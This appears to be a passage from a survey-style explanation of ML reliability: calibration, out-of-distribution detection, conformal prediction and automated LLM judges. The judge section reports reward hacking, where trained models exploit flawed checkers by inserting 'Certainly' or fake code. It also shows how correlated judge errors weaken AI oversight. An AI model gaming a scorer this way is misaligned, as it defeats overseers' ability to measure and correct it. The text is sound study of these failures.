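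*ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.08*

The ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all 1,000 essays in one bin, accuracy is 74%, average confidence is 78% and the ECE is only 0.04, because overconfidence on some essays and underconfidence on others partly cancel out.

Discrimination is a system's ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is the score expected when confidence is unrelated to correctness.

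A system can have either property without the other. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a system that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence. If that accuracy is 75%, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and the teacher learns nothing about which essays to check. Another system might report 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one. It is badly overconfident, but a teacher who checked every answer with confidence below 97% would catch every mistake.

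### Why confidence can rise far from the data

ReLU networks, a common type of classifier, become more confident as inputs get less like the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*.

These networks consist of units that pass on a positive signal unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. As long as no unit switches between these two behaviors, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one such function in each.

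Now take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. A straight line that leaves one of these regions can't re-enter it, and there are only finitely many, so the scaled input eventually reaches a region it never leaves. There the score for class k is

*α × (v[k] · x) + a[k]*

where v[k] and a[k] are fixed. The lead of the top class over every other class keeps growing with α, and since

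*confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + sum over the other classes of exp(−lead))*

confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, a lead of 2 gives 88% confidence and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same v[k] in that region, which is nearly always true of a trained network.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, but Hein and colleagues found high confidence on unfamiliar images too. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on ordinary test images, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on noise. They then trained a network to give all ten classes equal probability on noise images, including ones altered to raise its confidence. Confidence fell to 10.0% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes, and to 26.3% on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like the training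 images, confidence was still 76.4%.

### How calibration decays

Milder shifts also damage calibration. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of image corruption at five strengths each in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, an early large comparison of methods. With every method, accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruption got stronger. The table shows the ECE of three methods over the corrupted test sets. A quarter of those sets had an ECE at least as high as the upper-quartile figure.

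| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Rescaled confidence | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

To rescale, the developer uses the scores and correct answers for a validation set to calculate one number, a temperature, and then divides all future scores by it. If the score for "pass" is 3 higher than the score for "fail", confidence is 95%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 82%. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With two possible answers, the order of the essays by confidence also stays the same, so discrimination doesn't improve.

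Rescaling can fail under shift because its temperature suits the validation data. Ovadia and colleagues found that on shifted ad-click data, the rescaled predicted probabilities were worse than the original ones.

### What language models report about themselves

Users can simply ask a language model how sure it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private four-option questions to 15 models three times each. They scored the stated confidence with the Brier score:

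*Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²*

The score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence.

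That baseline is weaker evidence about calibration than it seems, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. No calibrated model can score worse than that, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, was clearly miscalibrated at 0.367.

Weak models tend to be the most overconfident. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the main models tested answered only 16% to 29% of questions correctly on a hard ten-option test, and all of them overstated their confidence. Better models have not solved the problem of telling success from failure. Rabanser and colleagues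 found newer agents no better than older ones at identifying which GAIA tasks they had failed.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Besides an average prediction, an ensemble of separately trained models gives a measure of how much they disagree about an input. If entropy measures uncertainty, then

*entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models' predictions + disagreement*

Suppose one model gives "pass" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's entropy is 0.47 bits, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both models had given 0.5, the average would be the same but the disagreement would be zero, which suggests the essay is borderline rather than unfamiliar.

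Ensembles did best on most of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, and five models were enough to get most of the benefit. But ensembles were still far from reliable. On genetic sequences that included bacteria missing from the training data, the best method was right less than 65% of the time when it gave an answer with at least 90% confidence.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that plausible models converge as training data grow, so they disagree less about everything, including inputs unlike the training data. In their small experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made this disagreement less useful for detecting unfamiliar images. An ensemble also can't reveal a mistake that all its members share.

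### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a way to recognise unfamiliar inputs directly. A detector computes a score from a classifier's output or hidden features for an input, and the system rejects the input if the score crosses a threshold. One common score is the probability of the top class. Another is the distance from the input's features to those of the training classes.

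Li and colleagues argue that neither score measures unfamiliarity. The output-based score measures how uncertain the classifier is between its training classes, and a familiar photograph with several objects in it can also cause that uncertainty. Feature distance depends on features that the classifier learned in order to tell those classes apart. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Because the training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, their features overlapped, and feature distance had an AUROC of only 0.537 for separating dogs from familiar images. In a test of 14 ImageNet models using output-based scores, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

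Training a network on some unfamiliar images helps it only with similar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Training another network to be unsure about a broad set of outside images reduced its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar classes by more than 10%. A hospital that wants its software to cope with a new scanner might therefore lose more than it gains from this training.

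A detector can catch an object in one colour and miss it in another. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 methods, partly on photographs of skin lesions with ink marks absent from the training images. For one widely used method, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most methods showed a similar weakness. The researchers also recoloured other objects in the photographs, which ruled out some other difference between the images as the cause.

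The likely cause is that colour varies a lot in the training features, and many detectors give little weight to directions with high variance. Removing the colour-sensitive directions reduced the problem for several methods. However, Anthony and colleagues found those directions by comparing marks of different colours, and a developer may have no examples of the next unexpected object to compare.

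Newer detectors do better on some tests. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a hard test in which the familiar classes also changed in appearance. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.498 to 0.690 for earlier ones, but still accepted 58% of unfamiliar images at the usual threshold. *TASTE* (2026) found that no method was consistently best across different kinds of shift.

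### Disagreement in meaning

For language models, a user can sample several answers to one question and see whether they agree. Semantic entropy takes these answers, groups those that mean the same, and produces the entropy of the groups:

*semantic entropy = −sum over groups g of p[g] × log p[g]*

Here p[g] is the share of answers in group g. Two answers usually go in the same group if another model judges that each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), five samples from a small model gave the options D, A, B, D and C. D has a share of 0.4 and the others have 0.2 each, so the entropy is 1.92 bits. This was above the cut-off, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which correctly answered B.

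The method can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defined an error as self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all meant the same as the model's wrong first answer. As models got larger, other errors became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

They also tested a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether an answer is wrong. Self-consistent errors are often specific to one model, so the researchers added a second probe that used the hidden states of another model reading the same answer. They trained the probes on one question set and tested them on another. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and the two question sets.

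| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model itself | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on both models | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy did poorly almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. But it also did poorly in tests that didn't select errors this way. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that agreement between samples was barely better than chance at separating right from wrong among answers to which two models gave a probability of at least 95%.

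Using the second model brings a real improvement, even when that model has only 3 billion parameters. This method requires answers already labelled right or wrong, and access to both models' hidden states, which companies rarely give users of their commercial models. It is also unlikely to catch a misconception that both models share.

### Declining to answer

Confidence prevents errors only if something acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated model can still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. The simplest response is to decline to answer below a threshold. If a wrong mark costs ten times as much as sending an essay to a teacher, the software should decline whenever

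*10 × (1 − confidence) > 1*

which means below 90% confidence. This rule is only as good as the calibration behind it.

Declining to answer can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. Suppose a model correctly marks 855 of 900 essays in the standard dialect and 60 of 100 in another.

| | Standard dialect | Other dialect | All essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it marks everything | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
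| Essays it marks after declining | 800 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 850 of 1,000 |
| Correct marks among those | 784 (98%) | 25 (50%) | 809 (95.2%) |

Overall accuracy rises, but students who write in the second dialect are more likely to get no mark, and the marks they do get are less accurate. This can happen when the software is most confident about the essays on which a shortcut misleads it. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found these widening gaps in real models, and warns that selective classification can seem to work well if nobody checks accuracy by group. Selective classification worked better on models that were equally accurate for all groups before they declined any inputs. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) reports that the researchers suggested training such models with group DRO.

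Training language models to reason can make them worse at declining to answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite this finding from AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with unanswerable questions.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the standard recipe. The developer takes n labelled examples that the model has not trained on and gives each a score:

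*score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct answer*

For an error rate of α, the developer sorts the scores and finds the score q in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For a new input, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 essays and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the cut-off is a probability of 0.3. An essay with a probability of 0.9 for "pass" gets the set {pass}. One with 0.6 for "pass" and 0.4 for "fail" gets {pass, fail}, and a teacher has to decide.

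The guarantee holds because the new essay's score, when ranked with the 99 old scores, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct mark. This works even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the sets may then be too large to be useful.

The 90% is an average over all inputs. If the sets contained the correct mark for 95% of 900 familiar essays and 45% of 100 unfamiliar ones, the guarantee would still hold. With enough labelled examples, a developer who knows the groups can calculate a separate q for each.

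The argument also requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of seeing them. Distribution shift breaks this condition. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated q on one MMLU subject and tested it on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Each of 16 models fell well short of the 90% target on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half.

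Their correction gives more weight to old questions that resemble the new ones. A classifier learns to distinguish old questions from new ones, and its output is used to compute importance weights like those used to predict accuracy under covariate shift. The method also gives some weight to an infinitely bad score, which makes the answer sets larger when few old questions are relevant. Median coverage, the share of sets containing the correct answer, rose for all 16 models, with the largest gains where the standard method had failed most, while the sets grew modestly.

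The correction uses a batch of new questions without their answers. Like other importance weighting, it therefore can't correct for concept shift. Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound on coverage, but the bound depends on how far the scores have shifted, which nobody can measure without labels.

Coverage can fail even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and the precision of the stored weights in eight small models. Coverage on a hard multiple-choice test averaged 90.2% when the settings matched those used to calculate q, but 63.9% when they differed, with a low of 50.8%. For example, if a correct answer has a probability of 35% against a single alternative, halving the temperature lowers it to 22%, so a cut-off of 30% would now exclude it. The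 effect varied widely, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target.

A developer can recalculate q after every change of settings. If the developer may not know which settings are in use, Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calculating q for each possible combination of settings and using the largest value. This restores the guarantee for every combination included, provided the questions have not shifted, but it produces larger sets.

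## When one system has all three failures: automated judges

An automated judge is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use judges because human marking is slow and expensive, and because an ordinary program cannot mark tasks such as essay writing, which have no answer key. A judge may give the same response two different scores, favour certain kinds of response, or do worse when a newer model writes the responses.

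### From a response to a ranking

A judge receives a task, one or two responses to it, and instructions that usually include a rubric (marking criteria). Sometimes it also gets a correct answer. It returns a pass or fail, a score, or a choice between the two responses, often with an explanation.

To rank models, developers average the judge's verdicts. Suppose a model answers a share q of questions correctly, and the judge accepts a share a of correct responses and a share b of wrong ones. Then

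*measured pass rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b*

If the judge accepts 90% of correct responses (a = 0.9) and 10% of wrong ones (b = 0.1), a model that is right 70% of the time has a pass rate of 66%, and one that is right 60% of the time has a pass rate of 58%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the ranking is correct. If the judge is lenient towards the weaker model's style and accepts 40% of its wrong responses, that model's pass rate rises to 70% and it ranks first.

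Errors spread further when developers train a model on the scores, because the model changes in whatever way raises them.

### Repeated and edited responses

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a project from the research organisation RAND, tests judges for inconsistency by editing responses whose correct score is known. Some edits keep the meaning but change the layout, reword the response or make it longer. Others reverse the correct verdict, since stability alone doesn't make a judge useful. The tests also include unedited copies.

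The table shows how often four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) gave the expected score, on average.

| Test | Student essays, scored 1 to 6 | Harmful content, yes or no | Security risks, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Three changes of layout | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
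| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Reversed verdict | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes disrupt judges more than wording changes is doubtful. On the essays, judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of the unedited copies, so a similar figure after a layout change doesn't show that the layout mattered. On security risks, paraphrases disrupted judges more than layout changes did. Each test also used only about ten responses, so a single judge's result has a margin of error of around 30 percentage points. Exactly matching a score on a six-point scale is also a strict standard. On essays written to fit particular score levels, GPT-4o was off by only 0.23 points on average.

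The results are more worrying for edits that reversed the correct verdict. On security risks, the judges gave the new correct verdict only half the time, although human reviewers had accepted the edits.

In another test, the researchers edited records of agents at work so that 16 broke the rubric and 16 complied with it. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both judged 81% of the records correctly, but they tended to make different kinds of errors. Claude missed 31% of the violations and wrongly flagged 6% of the compliant records, while Gemini missed 13% and wrongly flagged 25%.

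### Position, length and similar models

A judge that compares two responses may favour whichever comes first. To detect this, testers present each pair in both orders. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, use a strict measure:

*consistent accuracy = pairs where the judge picks the better response in both orders ÷ all pairs*

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, seeing each pair in both orders. It picks the better response both times for 60 pairs and the worse one both times for 10. For 25 pairs it picks whichever comes first, and for 5 whichever comes second. Its ordinary accuracy is 75%, its consistent accuracy is 60%, and its lean towards the first position is 25 − 5, or 20 points. A developer can treat the 30 inconsistent pairs as ties, which removes the effect of position. Swapping the order doesn't reveal the 10 pairs where the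 judge picks the worse response both times.

A judge that always picks the first response has an ordinary accuracy of 50% but a consistent accuracy of 0%. Random guessing gives a consistent accuracy of 25%. Before any special training, the three open models that Singh and colleagues used scored between 28% and 41% on new pairs of mathematics answers.

To measure a preference for length, testers can compare a response with a longer version that contains the same facts:

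*length lean = average of (score of longer version − score of original)*

The pass rates from Dev and colleagues can't be used for this, because they count how often a judge departs from the expected score and not whether the score is too high or too low. If nobody has written matched versions, testers can instead fit

*judge's score = constant + b × human rating + c × length*

A positive c means that the judge gives longer responses more credit than people do. The human ratings are necessary because a longer response may really be better.

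Judges also tend to favour their own outputs. Using a different model as the judge does not fully solve this, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found. They start from a measure of how far two models' errors overlap:

*error overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)*

Agreement here means the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate, with independent errors, would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If they actually agree on 95%, the overlap is (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.72. The original measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

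In one study, nine automated judges without an answer key marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions. The models also answered multiple-choice versions, which gave an independent measure of accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B was 41% accurate and Llama-3.1-70B was 51% accurate, so the judge had ranked the two models in the wrong order.

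The correlation between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model it marked averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Differences between the open and multiple-choice versions may explain some of the rest. But a judge without an answer key has to rely on what it knows, so it will probably accept the mistakes it would make itself. This could produce self-preference even if the judge doesn't recognise its own writing.

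### Newer models and unfamiliar responses

A judge trained on one generation of models will later have to mark responses from the next. Singh and colleagues simulated this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. Older or smaller models solved about 25% of them and newer or larger ones about 45%. The researchers trained judges on pairs of responses from one group or the other, each with one right and one wrong response. The table gives consistent accuracy on new problems for judges trained by combining worked judgements with comparisons between good and bad ones.

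| Judge | Trained on older models, tested on older | Trained on older, tested on newer | Trained on newer, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

Judges trained on older models' responses did worse on newer models' responses, but this drop overstates the effect of the shift because the newer responses are harder to judge. The same three judges were already 3 to 5 points worse on them before training, which accounts for the entire drop for the two smaller judges. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because they use the same test responses. Training on up-to-date responses raised consistent accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

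New problems caused a larger drop in accuracy. On responses from newer models, the Mistral judge trained on such responses had a consistent accuracy of 81.3% on problems from its training and 71.1% on new ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gave safety judges the harder task of deciding whether responses from four open models under attack were harmful, and compared their verdicts with 6,642 human-verified labels. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, three of the judges had accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Changing the cut-off between harmful and harmless didn't help much. On responses from one model, a judge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where chance is 0.5.

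To save labelling effort, the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out most of the easy refusals, so these figures do not show that safety judges are close to guessing on every response. People considered just 1,437 of the flagged responses, or 22%, harmful. This matters for research on attacks, because a study that relies on a judge would count flagged responses as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

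Stronger models can also make mistakes that are harder to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a judge that had no answer key and rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

### Training a model on a judge's scores

Suppose developers use a judge's scores for reinforcement learning, with 1 for the responses it accepts and 0 for the rest. A correct response then earns a on average and a wrong one earns b. The advantage of being correct is therefore

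*a − b*

If the errors are random, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 reduce this advantage from 1 to 0.8, so the model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. If a = b, the scores give no information about correctness, and if a is smaller than b, training pushes the model toward wrong answers.

Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% even though the scores for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With correct scores, it reached 76%. However, a Llama model in the same study collapsed when 30% of the scores were reversed.

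Consistent errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, and scored them with a checker that was accurate except for flaws they had planted.

- When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to use another format, and training was only slower.
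- When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", a model learned to add the word, but its accuracy stopped improving too early. Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an accurate checker.
- When it accepted any response containing "python", the model learned to write imitation code that ended in an arbitrary number. Accuracy fell to 0.6%.

The difference between the two words depends on the quality of the responses they usually appear in. The researchers measured this for each phrase by averaging how far the accurate checker rated responses containing it above or below the usual level. Rewarding a common phrase that tended to appear in poor responses led to collapse, while rewarding one that tended to appear in good responses usually just stopped progress early.

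The direction of a judge's errors can matter more than their frequency. In one experiment, a checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side, and training levelled off. The researchers then halved the accepted range so that it lay only above or only below the correct answer. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but it trained the models to consistently over- or underestimate, and the results were worse. A judge's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how training will turn out. The task was simple arithmetic and the flaws were artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often real judges have flaws this harmful.

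Over-optimization occurs when a model's score keeps rising while its true quality stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a larger scoring model to stand in for people. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model's outputs and the original's. When they generated many responses and kept the one with the highest score, the true gain followed

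*true gain = d × (α − β × d)*

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and returns to zero when d is 10. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, draws the lesson that developers have to evaluate the final system separately from the score used in training. Retraining the scorer on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less.

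*Better Call Reward* (2026) found the same divergence early in the training of a legal reasoning model.

| Training step | Score used in training | Accuracy on 84 test cases |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

With 84 cases, the drop between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the final result is clear. On 320 other cases, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

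Better instructions for the judge may not prevent this. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an automatic optimizer that learned to raise an agent's score by copying the judge's favoured wording, which was easier than doing more precise work. Wahi then revised a code-quality judge over six rounds, comparing it with labels for 54 code repositories. Several rounds of clearer rubrics didn't help. Making the judge write its reasons before its score did help, but agreement with the labels reached only 52%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cautions that a model had supplied 39 of the 54 labels, and that one such project can't show that better rubrics never work.

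Using an accurate checker helps more. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth training step, it mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers. Another option is to train the judge on known exploits. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where this prevented every collapse caused by false acceptances, but a new search still found exploits that the improved judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time. As with adversarial training, the protection was strongest against the kinds of input the judge had trained on.

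### Why a panel helps less than expected

If three judges were each 90% accurate and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 97% of the time. Real judges share errors. A common formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to r = 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3.

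Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. If this continues, replacing every judge on a panel with a better model will make each judge more accurate, but the errors that remain will be harder to catch by voting. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed.

Panels have done poorly in practice too. On the edited agent records, the best three-judge panel that Dev and colleagues found was 90.6% accurate, the same as the best single judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the judges almost always agreed but were usually wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that all the other judges had misjudged. If the judges' errors had been independent, it would have stayed at roughly 54%.

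A panel is still useful if its members make different mistakes. Developers can check this by having people label a sample and measuring how often the judges are wrong on the same examples. The labels are necessary because judges can agree and still be wrong.

### Do the failures come together?

Automated judges as a class have all three failures, but the studies mostly measured each failure on different judges. The studies therefore don't show whether a judge prone to one failure is likely to be prone to another.

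Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, looked at a similar question in more than 500 image classifiers. The classifiers identified animals, land use or tumours, and the researchers measured five properties:

- accuracy on familiar data
- the share of that accuracy kept on shifted data
- the share kept under adversarial changes
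- calibration
- the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs

They then calculated R² for each pair of properties, the share of the variation in one that a straight line can predict from the other. Most values were below 0.2. The clearest exception was between robustness to shift and calibration, with an R² of 0.20 to 0.32 depending on the task. Models that held up better under shift were also better calibrated. Models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to be slightly less robust to adversarial changes.

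This is compatible with the finding that accuracy on new data closely follows accuracy on familiar data, because Corso and colleagues divided the first accuracy by the second. That removes much of the relationship, as measures of effective robustness also try to do. They also subtracted the average result for each group of training methods before calculating R². Their result therefore means that, among models built in similar ways, one property is a poor predictor of another. A training method can still improve several properties at once.

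Ensembles improved everything except detection of unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning a pretrained model improved detection and robustness to shift the most. Only adversarial training consistently made models much more robust to adversarial changes, but it lowered both ordinary accuracy and robustness to shift on the animal photographs. Rescaling confidence improved only calibration.

In these results, improving one measure usually leaves the others unchanged. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that funded the study, warns that it may also leave unmeasured properties unchanged, including performance in real use. CSET therefore advises regulators against relying on a single test for reliability, and recommends choosing the properties that matter for each use. An advantage of this independence is that developers can often fix one property without damaging another.

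The study didn't measure whether answers change between runs or errors are biased against a group. It supports testing for each failure separately, but it can't show how these two failures relate to the others.

### Which remedies help with which failures

The table compares the main remedies. A remedy that "leaves alone" a failure may still be worth using for another reason. For example, rescaling confidence doesn't correct any answers, but it can help people decide which ones to check.

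| Remedy | Answers that vary | Errors that lean one way | Errors on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable arithmetic | Reduces | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Voting over repeated answers | Reduces | Leaves alone; can worsen if the system is usually wrong | Leaves alone; can worsen if the system is usually wrong |
| Combining separately trained models | Reduces | Leaves shared errors alone | Often reduces |
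| Combining several wordings or orders | Reduces | Reduces if wording or order causes the lean | Leaves alone |
| Training for consistent answers | Reduces on familiar tasks | Leaves alone | Can worsen |
| Labels that measure the right thing | Leaves alone | Reduces | Leaves alone |
| Giving small groups more weight | Leaves alone | Reduces for those groups; can worsen for others | Reduces if only the mix of groups changes |
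| Broader training data | No clear effect | Leaves alone if the new data share the lean | Reduces |
| Adversarial training | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Reduces for the attacks it covers; can worsen for natural shifts |
| Rescaled confidence | Leaves alone | Leaves alone | Leaves alone |
| Declining to answer | Leaves alone | Can worsen gaps between groups | Reduces if confidence is low on unfamiliar data |

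### An order for testing

Someone who doesn't know which failure a system has can start with the tests that take the least effort. The first two can be run without knowing the correct answers, and their results make the later tests easier to interpret.

1. Run the same inputs at least five times with the same settings. If the outputs change, the system is inconsistent, and the rate of change is a baseline for the next test.
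2. Change the wording, layout or order without changing the meaning. If 20% of outputs change between identical runs and 30% change after a paraphrase, only the extra 10 points are evidence of sensitivity to wording.
3. Make edits that should change the output. If it stays the same, the system may be stable only because it ignores part of the input.
4. Average the repeated outputs and compare them with labels that people have checked, separately for each group of inputs. If the average error in a group is clearly above or below zero, the errors lean in that direction.
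5. Label a sample from the setting where the system will work, and compare accuracy there with accuracy on familiar data. To find out whether the new inputs are simply harder, test a second system that trained on similar data from the new setting.
6. If a model trains on the system's scores, keep some human-checked cases out of training and test the model on them at regular intervals. Stop when the score rises but accuracy on those cases falls.
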